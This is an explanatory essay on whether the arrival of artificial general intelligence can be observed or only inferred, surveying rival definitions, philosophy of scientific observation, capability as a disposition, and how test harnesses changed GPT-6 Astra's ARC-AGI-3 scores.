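# Artificial General Intelligence: Something We Can Observe, or Only Infer?

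## The question and the main definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The phrase caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable, humanlike machine, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their aim, and people often speak of it as something that will arrive, or has arrived, on a particular date.

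Anyone with the log and an answer key can check the claim that a model solved a particular problem. They can't check the claim that the model is generally intelligent in the same way, because it also covers problems that nobody has yet given the model, under conditions that nobody has yet tried.

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI often agree about what it did. In 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote that they saw "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that readers largely accepted their account of what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. A similar disagreement followed in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said that the company's GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman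 says AGI has arrived*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model's test results impressive but no proof of AGI.

Could people observe the arrival of AGI, or could they only infer it from evidence? The answer depends on what "observe" and "AGI" mean.

### A working vocabulary

Being generally intelligent is a state that lasts, like being fluent in Dutch, whereas a model's solving a problem is an event that ends. "AGI has arrived" treats the start of this state as an event, but not every state starts at a moment that anyone could name. A learner can become fluent in Dutch without doing so on a particular day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

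Observation, in a rough everyday sense, is finding something out by looking, or by reading a record or an instrument that one has reason to trust. Inference is the step from what one has observed to a claim that goes further, as when a doctor sees a rash and infers measles. An inferred claim can still be about as certain as any claim gets. For example, nobody has ever seen a living dinosaur, but we can safely infer that dinosaurs existed.

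A capability is what a system would do across a range of tasks and conditions, rather than what it did on one occasion. A sleeping chess master still has the ability to play chess, and a model still has its capabilities when nobody is running it. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. For example, a model that could write a computer virus and always refuses has the capability but not the propensity.

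A benchmark is a standard test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as a procedure in which testers have a system produce outputs for a fixed set of inputs whose desired outcomes they already know, then score the responses. The score summarizes many responses in one number. A threshold is the level on a scale, or the list of conditions, that a system must meet for people to count it as AGI, like the pass mark of an exam.

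### Four kinds of definition

François Chollet cites a 2007 survey that collected at least 70 definitions of intelligence, and "AGI" has no single agreed definition either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat the term as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications, and warns that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. Current arguments rely mostly on four kinds of definition.

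The economic kind of definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, where the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people still quote the charter's wording. An observer who adopts this definition has to look at which jobs AI systems do, how well they do them compared with the people who did them before, and how much supervision they need.

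Researchers disagree about where to look for evidence that AI outperforms people at most work. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is a property of the state of the world, not of an AI system, so a laboratory test of the system alone could never settle it. For example, they say that whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. Others would define AGI by what a system could do if people let it, which could be tested with trial tasks in a laboratory.

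Google DeepMind's framework takes that second view. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system on performance, which is how it compares with people at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given level. Their levels for general systems run from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" to superintelligence, and they think "Competent AGI" best fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI. A Competent AGI performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. For writing in English, for example, "skilled adults" means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The system must also be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks such as cooking.

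Under this definition, an observer checks a system's percentile on each task, then counts the tasks on which it reaches the required percentile. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks and declined to set the share a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%.

A third kind of definition borrows the methods psychologists use to test human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The definition uses ten broad abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, auditory processing and speed. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying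 which test results rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI Score", and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

The observer gives the system tasks adapted from human test batteries and records a profile of its abilities. When Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These figures are dated, but they show that a profile can reveal differences between abilities that a total score hides. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are measuring human-level ability, not economic value.

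Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a similar profile. Their ten faculties overlap only partly with the list above and include attention, social cognition, and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would test the system on private tasks that no model has seen in training, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report where the system falls in the human distribution on each faculty.

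The fourth kind of definition concerns learning. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it had. He doesn't define it as skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with training data. His example is chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that would have served for many other things. We can therefore safely infer intelligence from a person's chess skill, but not from a machine's, because the machine may have reached the same skill by some other route.

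ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, turns this into a definition of AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans" (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Series*). *ARC-AGI Series* also rejects the economic definition as an incorrect measure of intelligence. The foundation's current benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), measures learning efficiency by counting actions. The test-taker enters a small turn-based world on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out both the rules and what would count as winning. Testers compare the number of actions it needs with the number that people need on first contact. They count only actions that affect the environment, not reasoning inside the model. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness (the software around a model during a test,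 which controls its memory, tools and number of attempts) and 99.9% with OpenAI's, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

ARC Prize (2025) offers a second, more practical criterion: people will have achieved AGI when they can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. The observer's job is different here, because they must search for such tasks to establish that none remain.

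Aguilera Briones compares DeepMind's levels, the profile of human abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency, and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. Two careful observers using different definitions can therefore study the same system and reach different verdicts without either being wrong about what it did.

### Three candidate answers

One answer is that AGI is observable. The casual version is that we will know it when we see it, as a friend of the writer says in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, comparing AGI to obscenity. Some people say they have already seen it. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it.

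A more careful form relies on an operational definition, which equates a concept with the outcome of a stated procedure. Suppose being an AGI just means scoring 100% on the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Then anyone who runs the battery and reads "100%" has observed an AGI, much as someone who reads a thermometer has observed the temperature. Morris and colleagues lean this way when they write that demonstrating the required tasks at the required level should be enough to declare a system an AGI, even if no one deploys it.

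Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is observable, contrasting it with the atomic bomb. The explosion of a bomb made it obvious that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. They argue that AGI has no capability threshold of similar significance, and that the release of o3 counts against "we'll know it when we see it", since some people saw a step change and others saw marginal improvement.

Another answer is that AGI can only be inferred. On this view, a system has or lacks general intelligence regardless of what anyone thinks, but people can observe only its performance and must infer from that whether it is generally intelligent. Much AI research works this way. Researchers test language models on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science, then take the results "as evidence for or against" general intelligence, in the words of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

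One passage in Morris and colleagues fits this answer better than the previous one. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that passes most of a broad and growing benchmark "can be assumed" to have the matching generality, but only "for practical purposes", because there might always be a further test that it would fail. They expect that at some point any undiscovered failures will be too odd or too specialised to matter in practice. Even so, assuming generality for practical purposes means inferring it from evidence.

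The remaining answer is that there is no fact about whether AGI has arrived until people choose a convention. Similarly, a birth certificate can show that someone is legally an adult only because the law has set an age of adulthood. If the law had never set one, no examination of a seventeen-year-old could show whether she was legally an adult.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes this answer by treating AGI as a relation, written AGI(*A* | 𝒯, μ, Π, *B*). *A* is the system, and μ is the task distribution, meaning the set of tasks the claim covers and the weight each one gets. The remaining terms describe the setting in which the claim holds, including a fixed way of evaluating the system and a fixed budget of resources. Without a task distribution, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false, just as "Leeds is to the north" is undefined until someone says north of what. The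 argument is compatible with progress in AI and with measuring it, but it rules out calling a system AGI without specifying these terms.

Aguilera Briones reaches a similar conclusion by considering values. The rival definitions reflect different judgments about which achievements count, so more evidence about capabilities may not end the dispute. It therefore matters who has the authority to adopt a definition, certify that a system meets it, and revise it later.

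### From behaviour to verdict

People who hold different ones of these answers can accept the same record of what a model did. They disagree somewhere between that record and the announcement that the model is AGI. The process has five stages: behaviour, score, ability, threshold and verdict. The model does something under particular conditions. Testers mark what it did and combine the marks into a score. Someone interprets the score as a measure of an ability, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Someone sets the threshold, the amount of that ability that counts as AGI. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the verdict is that the model is AGI.

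The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues goes from behaviour to a score, then to an ability, and finally to a verdict. Testers tell a model a story and later ask for the gist. If the model gives it, they award marks towards long-term memory storage, which makes up 10% of the total score. They take the marks to show that the model can store new memories in general, not just remember this story. A system that reaches the threshold of 100% across all ten abilities is judged to be AGI.

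## What counts as observing something

People judging whether a system is AGI start with something they plainly observe, such as a proof on a screen, and end with a verdict that many of them dispute. At some point they stop observing and start inferring. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about where that point is, mostly using examples such as electrons and distant moons, and their answers lead to different conclusions about whether AGI can be observed.

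### From the naked eye to the neutrino detector

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counted a thing as observable only if people would perceive it without instruments when it was in front of them. By this rule, the moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could travel there and look, but bacteria are not, because nobody could see one with the naked eye from any position. Many philosophers find the rule too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009).

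Under van Fraassen's rule, the text on the screen is observable but a model's general ability isn't, because nobody could see, from any position, what the model would do with tasks it hasn't been given. The rule makes human abilities unobservable too. Nobody sees fluency in Dutch in this sense, yet a Dutch speaker can usually tell after a few minutes of conversation whether someone else is fluent. If AGI were unobservable only by van Fraassen's standard, that wouldn't be much of an obstacle to knowing about it.

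Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that any line between observing and inferring would be arbitrary. A person can look at something through empty space, a window, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope or a strong one, and no step in the series is obviously the one where observing ends. AI has a similar series. A person can read a model's answer, a log of the answer, a program's count of the answers that match the answer key, an average of many such counts, or an estimate of ability that a statistical model computes from those averages.

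Maxwell's series works because every lens shows the same object. In the AI series, the subject changes at some point from what the model did to what it would do, and no improvement to the log would let us observe the latter. People may not agree on exactly where the change happens, but they can still distinguish the clear cases, just as they can tell noon from midnight without agreeing on exactly when the afternoon ends.

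Dudley Shapere used the word "observation" much more broadly, arguing in 1982 that physicists directly observe the inside of the Sun when they detect neutrinos from it. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so they fly straight out of the core, whereas the light we see comes from the surface. Although nobody sees a neutrino, Shapere argued that physicists can get information about the core from the detector because they have a theory of how the core produces neutrinos, how neutrinos travel and how the detector responds.

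By that standard, people could observe AGI if they had an equally good theory of how general ability produces test results. They would have to know that a high score came from general ability and couldn't easily have come from something else, such as practice on similar questions. The neutrino case also shows that an error in part of the theory can take decades to resolve. The first detector caught only about a third of the neutrinos physicists had predicted, and they needed decades to establish that the rest had changed on the way into types the detector couldn't register.

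James Bogen and James Woodward (1988) shifted attention from what people can observe to what they can establish. They distinguished data, the records an investigation produces, from phenomena, the stable facts investigators use the data to find. Someone who measures the melting point of lead gets a scatter of thermometer readings, each affected by the sample, the instrument and the timing. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327.5°C, which the investigator infers by discarding bad readings and averaging the others. Data can also pick up unrelated events, as when Bernard Katz's recordings of electrical activity in nerves registered the footsteps of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside.

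This distinction fits AI well, with transcripts as the data and capabilities as the phenomena. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability in nearly these terms, as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A model can fail one item because the question was ambiguous or because a program misread its answer, so the paper calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". On this view, the important question is whether anyone has data good enough to establish AGI, and it matters little whether AGI deserves the word "observable". AGI would be a far broader phenomenon than the melting point of one metal.

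### What observers bring with them

Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is "a 'theory-laden' undertaking" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, 2011), meaning that what people already know about a thing shapes how they observe it. Thomas Kuhn supported a similar claim in 1962 with an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported seeing an ordinary red one, and could describe the card correctly only after repeated showings.

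Scientists can often correct for this effect of expectations, so people who expect AGI soon and people who don't can still have evidence in common. In the 1920s the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain elements give off particles under radioactive bombardment. Both relied on assistants who watched a screen for faint flashes. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched the equipment between its normal setting and one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at about the same rate either way, and everyone involved then rejected Pettersson's data.

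Scientists with opposed theories can also get the same results. Joseph Priestley thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and he didn't believe in oxygen. Antoine Lavoisier came to think that burning uses up oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that they still reported the same water levels when they ran the same test on a sample of gas, though each took the water level to measure something different.

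People who disagree about AGI can share transcripts and scores more easily than impressions. *Theory Laden*, a paper on the psychology of scientific observation, links theory's influence on perception to ambiguous material and difficult judgements, but rejects the conclusion that scientific knowledge is merely relative. Deciding whether a conversation has revealed general intelligence involves both. Something like Chadwick's trick would help, such as having people judge several systems without knowing which one is new.

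### The explosion that nobody could miss

These philosophers were all asking how people find out about a thing. In their 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether there is any particular thing to find. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and its impact was immediate, first on the war and then on world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no threshold of special significance and its economic effects to take decades to spread, whereas many people expect it to be so powerful and humanlike that everyone will notice.

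They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each. Some definitions are based on impact, such as OpenAI's phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. They object that this describes the world rather than the system, and that people can't use it to determine whether a system is AGI when they want to know. Nobody can build a laboratory imitation of real work messy enough to be convincing, so people would have to put AI into workplaces everywhere before they knew whether it could do the jobs.

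Other definitions depend on a system's internals, meaning whether it understands causes, plans and learns skills as people do. Researchers find these hard to observe or even characterise, so they use behaviour as a stand-in. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. For each such test, developers have managed to build systems that pass without the humanlike internals it was supposed to reveal.

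That leaves behaviour in controlled settings, which in practice means benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defines parity between humans and machines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They complain that developers respond to such definitions by building systems that beat the benchmark and may not be useful for anything else.

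From this they conclude that people can apply the label "AGI" meaningfully only in retrospect. AGI matters because of the impact people expect from it, but a definition has to refer to properties of the system, which only partly determine that impact. The impact also depends on the products, laws and working habits that people build around the system. When a company releases a model, people have yet to make most of those choices, so whether the model will transform anything is still open.

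The argument that we can recognise AGI only in retrospect works if "AGI" means a system that goes on to transform the economy. It doesn't work against Morris and colleagues, who mean a level of performance that a system could demonstrate before anyone deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that such a level has no special importance. They may be right, but unimportant thresholds can still be easy to observe. A hiker with a GPS receiver knows when she has passed 1,000 metres, although nothing happens there. Narayanan and Kapoor also set aside definitions based on a system's internals, partly because they care about impact. Someone who cares about internals, and expects better tools for studying them, could still use such a definition.

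Hindsight may not settle the matter either. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggesting that future observers might see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads this as a historical claim, not a claim that OpenAI had measured AGI and Astra had passed. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people won't be able to find a turning point even afterwards.

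The bomb is also an imperfect example of something observable, because only people near the test site could see the explosion. The United States learned of the first Soviet test in September 1949, after an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. Specialists analysed the dust and inferred that a bomb had exploded, and President Truman announced it later that month. The inference was so convincing because it relied on a theory of nuclear fission that everyone involved accepted.

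### Physicists "observe" the Higgs boson

In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the word "observation" for something even harder to see directly. *Observation of a New Particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) reported evidence for what turned out to be the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s. A Higgs boson decays almost instantly, so a detector can record only what it decays into, such as a pair of photons, and many ordinary processes produce the same things. The team used simulations and control measurements to estimate how many such events to expect without a new particle, and found an excess at a mass of about 126 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics). They had fixed the two most precise analyses before looking at that year's data, so that they couldn't adjust their methods to fit what they hoped to see.

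Physicists measure such an excess in sigmas, or standard deviations. By convention they claim a discovery at five sigma, which means that without a new particle, chance would produce an excess at least that large about three times in ten million. The ATLAS excess reached 5.9 sigma. But chance could have produced a bump at any of many masses, and allowing for that lowered the figure to 5.1, according to Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*.

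Nobody derived the five-sigma threshold from first principles. Grosso and colleagues trace it to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance creates a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so he expected several false ones every year. Physicists also had reason to distrust their ability to judge graphs by eye. A program called GAME hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred that it had simulated from a smooth curve. In its first use, the physicist picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. More recently, ATLAS and CMS, the other large detector team, both saw a signal near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma. It vanished when they collected more data (*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics*, 2019).

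In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, Lyons (2013) suggests dropping the uniform five-sigma rule and requiring more evidence for more surprising claims. He would accept about three sigma for a way of producing top quarks that the standard theory already predicted, five for the Higgs boson, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. According to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), most particle physicists would have bet that the Higgs boson existed well before there was direct evidence for it.

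The observation of the Higgs boson involved instruments, statistics and a conventional cutoff, so needing them doesn't by itself rule out observing AGI. But the physicists could calculate what they would see if the particle didn't exist. Nobody can calculate how a system with enormous training and no general intelligence would score on a set of benchmarks, so AI researchers have no agreed baseline to compare a high score with.

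The two cutoffs also serve different purposes. Five sigma is a standard for how sure physicists must be that a particle is there. They did not also have to decide how much of some property a particle needs to count as a Higgs boson. A threshold for AGI sets how much ability is enough, and a person could be completely sure of a system's scores and still not know whether it qualifies.

AI research does share physics' problem of looking in many places. Anyone who searches hundreds of benchmarks after a model's release can find a result that looks like general intelligence and another that looks like its absence. Grosso and colleagues recommend that physicists state exactly which places they searched, and the same advice would suit people who announce that AGI exists or deny it.

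### Recognising AGI on sight

Some people think they can recognize AGI without statistics. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI in o3. He dismissed benchmarks and advised readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he conceded that simple questions could trick o3, but maintained that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. He also didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI.

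Others judged o3 differently. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument "half-assed". Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, wrote that he didn't really know whether o3 was AGI (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought people could credibly call it "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that such observers have different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between an impressive model and a useful one varies greatly between them.

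Recognition on sight is worth trusting when people have checked it. An experienced birdwatcher can name a warbler from a glimpse, and we believe her because she has often been right when someone got a better look at the bird. Nobody has had such feedback about AGI, and without it, a confident impression may be no better than the choices of the physicist who used GAME. Cowen's impression is still evidence that o3 answered a wide range of questions better than a well-read person expected. It is evidence of AGI only when combined with a view about what AGI is, and he was willing to leave that open.

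Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on a Chinese business news site, argues that GPT-6 Astra has not reached AGI because, if it had, people would no longer be disputing it. This assumes that AGI would be obvious to everyone. But Priestley had collected oxygen and still denied that it existed. A dispute about AGI could likewise continue after AGI had arrived, especially if the people involved meant different things by the term.

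### A capability is a disposition

A capability concerns what a system would do, so it is what philosophers call a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass that nobody has dropped. Harding and Sharadin (2024) give an account of this kind in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

In one thought experiment, a man named Kevin may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer proves little, since he might have guessed. In another, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It could print a correct proof, because any text has some tiny chance of coming out, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics. Ability therefore requires reliability, and people have to decide how much. For example, Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra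 could work independently for 12 hours if people accepted a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes if they required 80%.

One wrong answer doesn't prove much either. Kevin may make more mistakes when someone dims the lights, but he hasn't lost his skill. Similarly, a language model can fail with one wording of a question and succeed with another. Even a long run of right answers can mislead. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, which happens to give the same result. Harding and Sharadin cite real cases of both. Researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. Others found that an older language model, BERT, did well on tests of logical inference mainly by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they had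 designed to defeat these shortcuts.

In the full definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a certain wording of the prompt, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. The clause about explanation replaces "trying", so that nobody has to decide whether models have intentions.

Testers can check the clause by changing the input. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is 24 + 34?", and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to print 57 whatever the question gets the original question right, but its answer doesn't change when the numbers do. Testers throw out such answers before counting successes, and repeat the exercise under several sets of conditions.

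This account also allows for abilities that nobody ever sees. Suppose a company puts a perfect filter around a model that can write convincing phishing emails. Users will never get such an email, but the model still has the general ability, and only the combination of model and filter lacks it.

Even a claim about addition involves some inference, because someone has to judge which explanation of the output is best. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't fully settle that question, and they suggest looking inside the model when behaviour leaves the answer open. Addition requires very little inference, since testers can easily rule out the likely alternatives. AGI would involve a huge number of abilities, many of them much harder to check.

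### One success and nearly everything

If a model writes a correct proof without help, then it can do so at least once under those conditions. Later failures don't change that, but it takes more tests to show that the model can prove such things reliably.

On most performance-based definitions, "this system is AGI" means roughly that the system would reliably succeed at nearly every task in some very large set, given the right conditions for each. Any record of what a system did covers a finite number of tasks, so even a system with a perfect record might fail at many of the others.

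Testing a random sample of tasks can support a conclusion about tasks that weren't tested. A system that fails one task in a hundred will pass 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a perfect run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But this evidence covers only the set of tasks the testers drew from, and they can't draw at random from everything people can do because nobody has a list of it. A low failure rate also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered slips or an entire kind of work that the system can't do.

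A narrow sample of tasks can mislead badly. 吴 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. Someone who had seen only the mathematics score might have expected the office work to be easy for it.

Failures look more decisive than successes. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats o3's score on those puzzles as conclusive evidence against Cowen's claim, but says a human-level score wouldn't have shown human-level general intelligence. It also says that a model that can't play hangman is far from AGI, though a later model wouldn't be AGI just because it could play.

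Despite this asymmetry, refuting a claim of AGI is also harder than it looks. A lost game of hangman shows only that the model lost that game. On Harding and Sharadin's account, saying that the model can't play means that it would not succeed reliably under any background conditions, and nobody can test them all. If a definition of AGI requires competence at only most tasks, a system could also be unable to play hangman and still qualify. The best evidence against a claim of AGI is a broad group of tasks that people find easy and that the system keeps failing after its developers have seriously tried to help it. An operational definition removes much of the difficulty by fixing the tasks and conditions in advance, but passing then shows only that the system passed those tasks under those conditions.

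### How much theory observers share

A doctor who examines a feverish patient with red spots might report seeing spots, measles symptoms, or a case of measles. Each report relies on more theory than the one before. If a colleague objects to "measles", the doctor can go back to "spots". *Terminal obsession*, a philosophical chapter on scientific experience, calls this "winding back". An observer can wind back a report about AI in the same way, from "it is generally intelligent" to "it can do mathematics", then to "it proved the theorem", and then to "it printed these lines".

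People tend to call a report an observation when nobody they are talking to disputes the theory behind it. "It proved the theorem" relies on a good deal of logic, and usually on trust in whoever or whatever checked the proof, but few people would object to calling it an observation. A thermometer reading also depends on theory. *Observation* (Kosso, 1998) suggests that this needn't be circular, because the theory supporting an observation can be independent of the theory being tested. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer relies on the theory that mercury expands as it warms, but is testing for a fever.

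With AGI, those two theories often overlap. Someone who treats a benchmark score as an observation of general intelligence assumes that the benchmark measures it, which is usually what the other side denies. That assumption could become as uncontroversial as the expansion of mercury if researchers agreed on what they meant by AGI and learned which results only a generally capable system could produce. People might then talk about observing AGI the way doctors talk about seeing measles. As of 2026 researchers have done neither, so a person who reports having observed AGI has observed outputs and scores and inferred general intelligence from them.

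## From recorded behaviour to a test score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement that launched the model in September 2026, claimed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, ARC Prize published that score next to a second one for the same model, 62.7%. ARC Prize had obtained both, and neither was a mistake. They differ mainly because of the software around the model. To turn a transcript into a score, testers have to choose that software, as well as the tasks, the budget, the marking scheme, the averaging method and the people to compare with.

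### Tasks that the system hasn't seen

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions, and players don't need language or knowledge of the world to learn them. ARC Prize tried the games on people and revised or dropped any that proved too hard. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Choosing tasks this way is a good way to find ones that people can learn and machines can't. It also makes the games a poor sample of human intellectual work, most of which involves language and knowledge, so a high score is little evidence of skill at nursing or law.

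Testers also want tasks that are new to the system. If a model's training data included the questions and answers, it may repeat the answers instead of working them out, which researchers call contamination. ARC Prize has therefore published only 25 of the games, and it tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set. Its testing policy requires AI companies to agree not to keep data from these tests. The foundation accepts that some tasks may still leak, because testers have to send them to the companies' servers. It looks for signs of leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

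Secrecy doesn't prevent a milder kind of contamination, practice on similar tasks. A developer could train a model on the public games, or on thousands of imitations, and the model would then have experience that the human players lacked when it attempted the private games. Its success would still be real, but weaker evidence of an ability to learn from scratch. Even new tasks can have this problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the first Slay the Spire had been popular for years, so the model may have learned about similar play in training.

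### Two harnesses

A language model takes in and produces text, so to play a game it needs software, called a harness, that describes the board, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier play it sees. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces the record with a summary when it grows too long, which engineers call compaction.

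OpenAI had already argued in July that such features matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly at the games, and OpenAI's researchers found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

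*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives these scores and costs for Astra on the semi-private games. Each row is a setting for how much the model reasons, and costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
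| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer moves and so made fewer requests. In the other harness, the reasoning effort setting hardly mattered. Even with it set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW.

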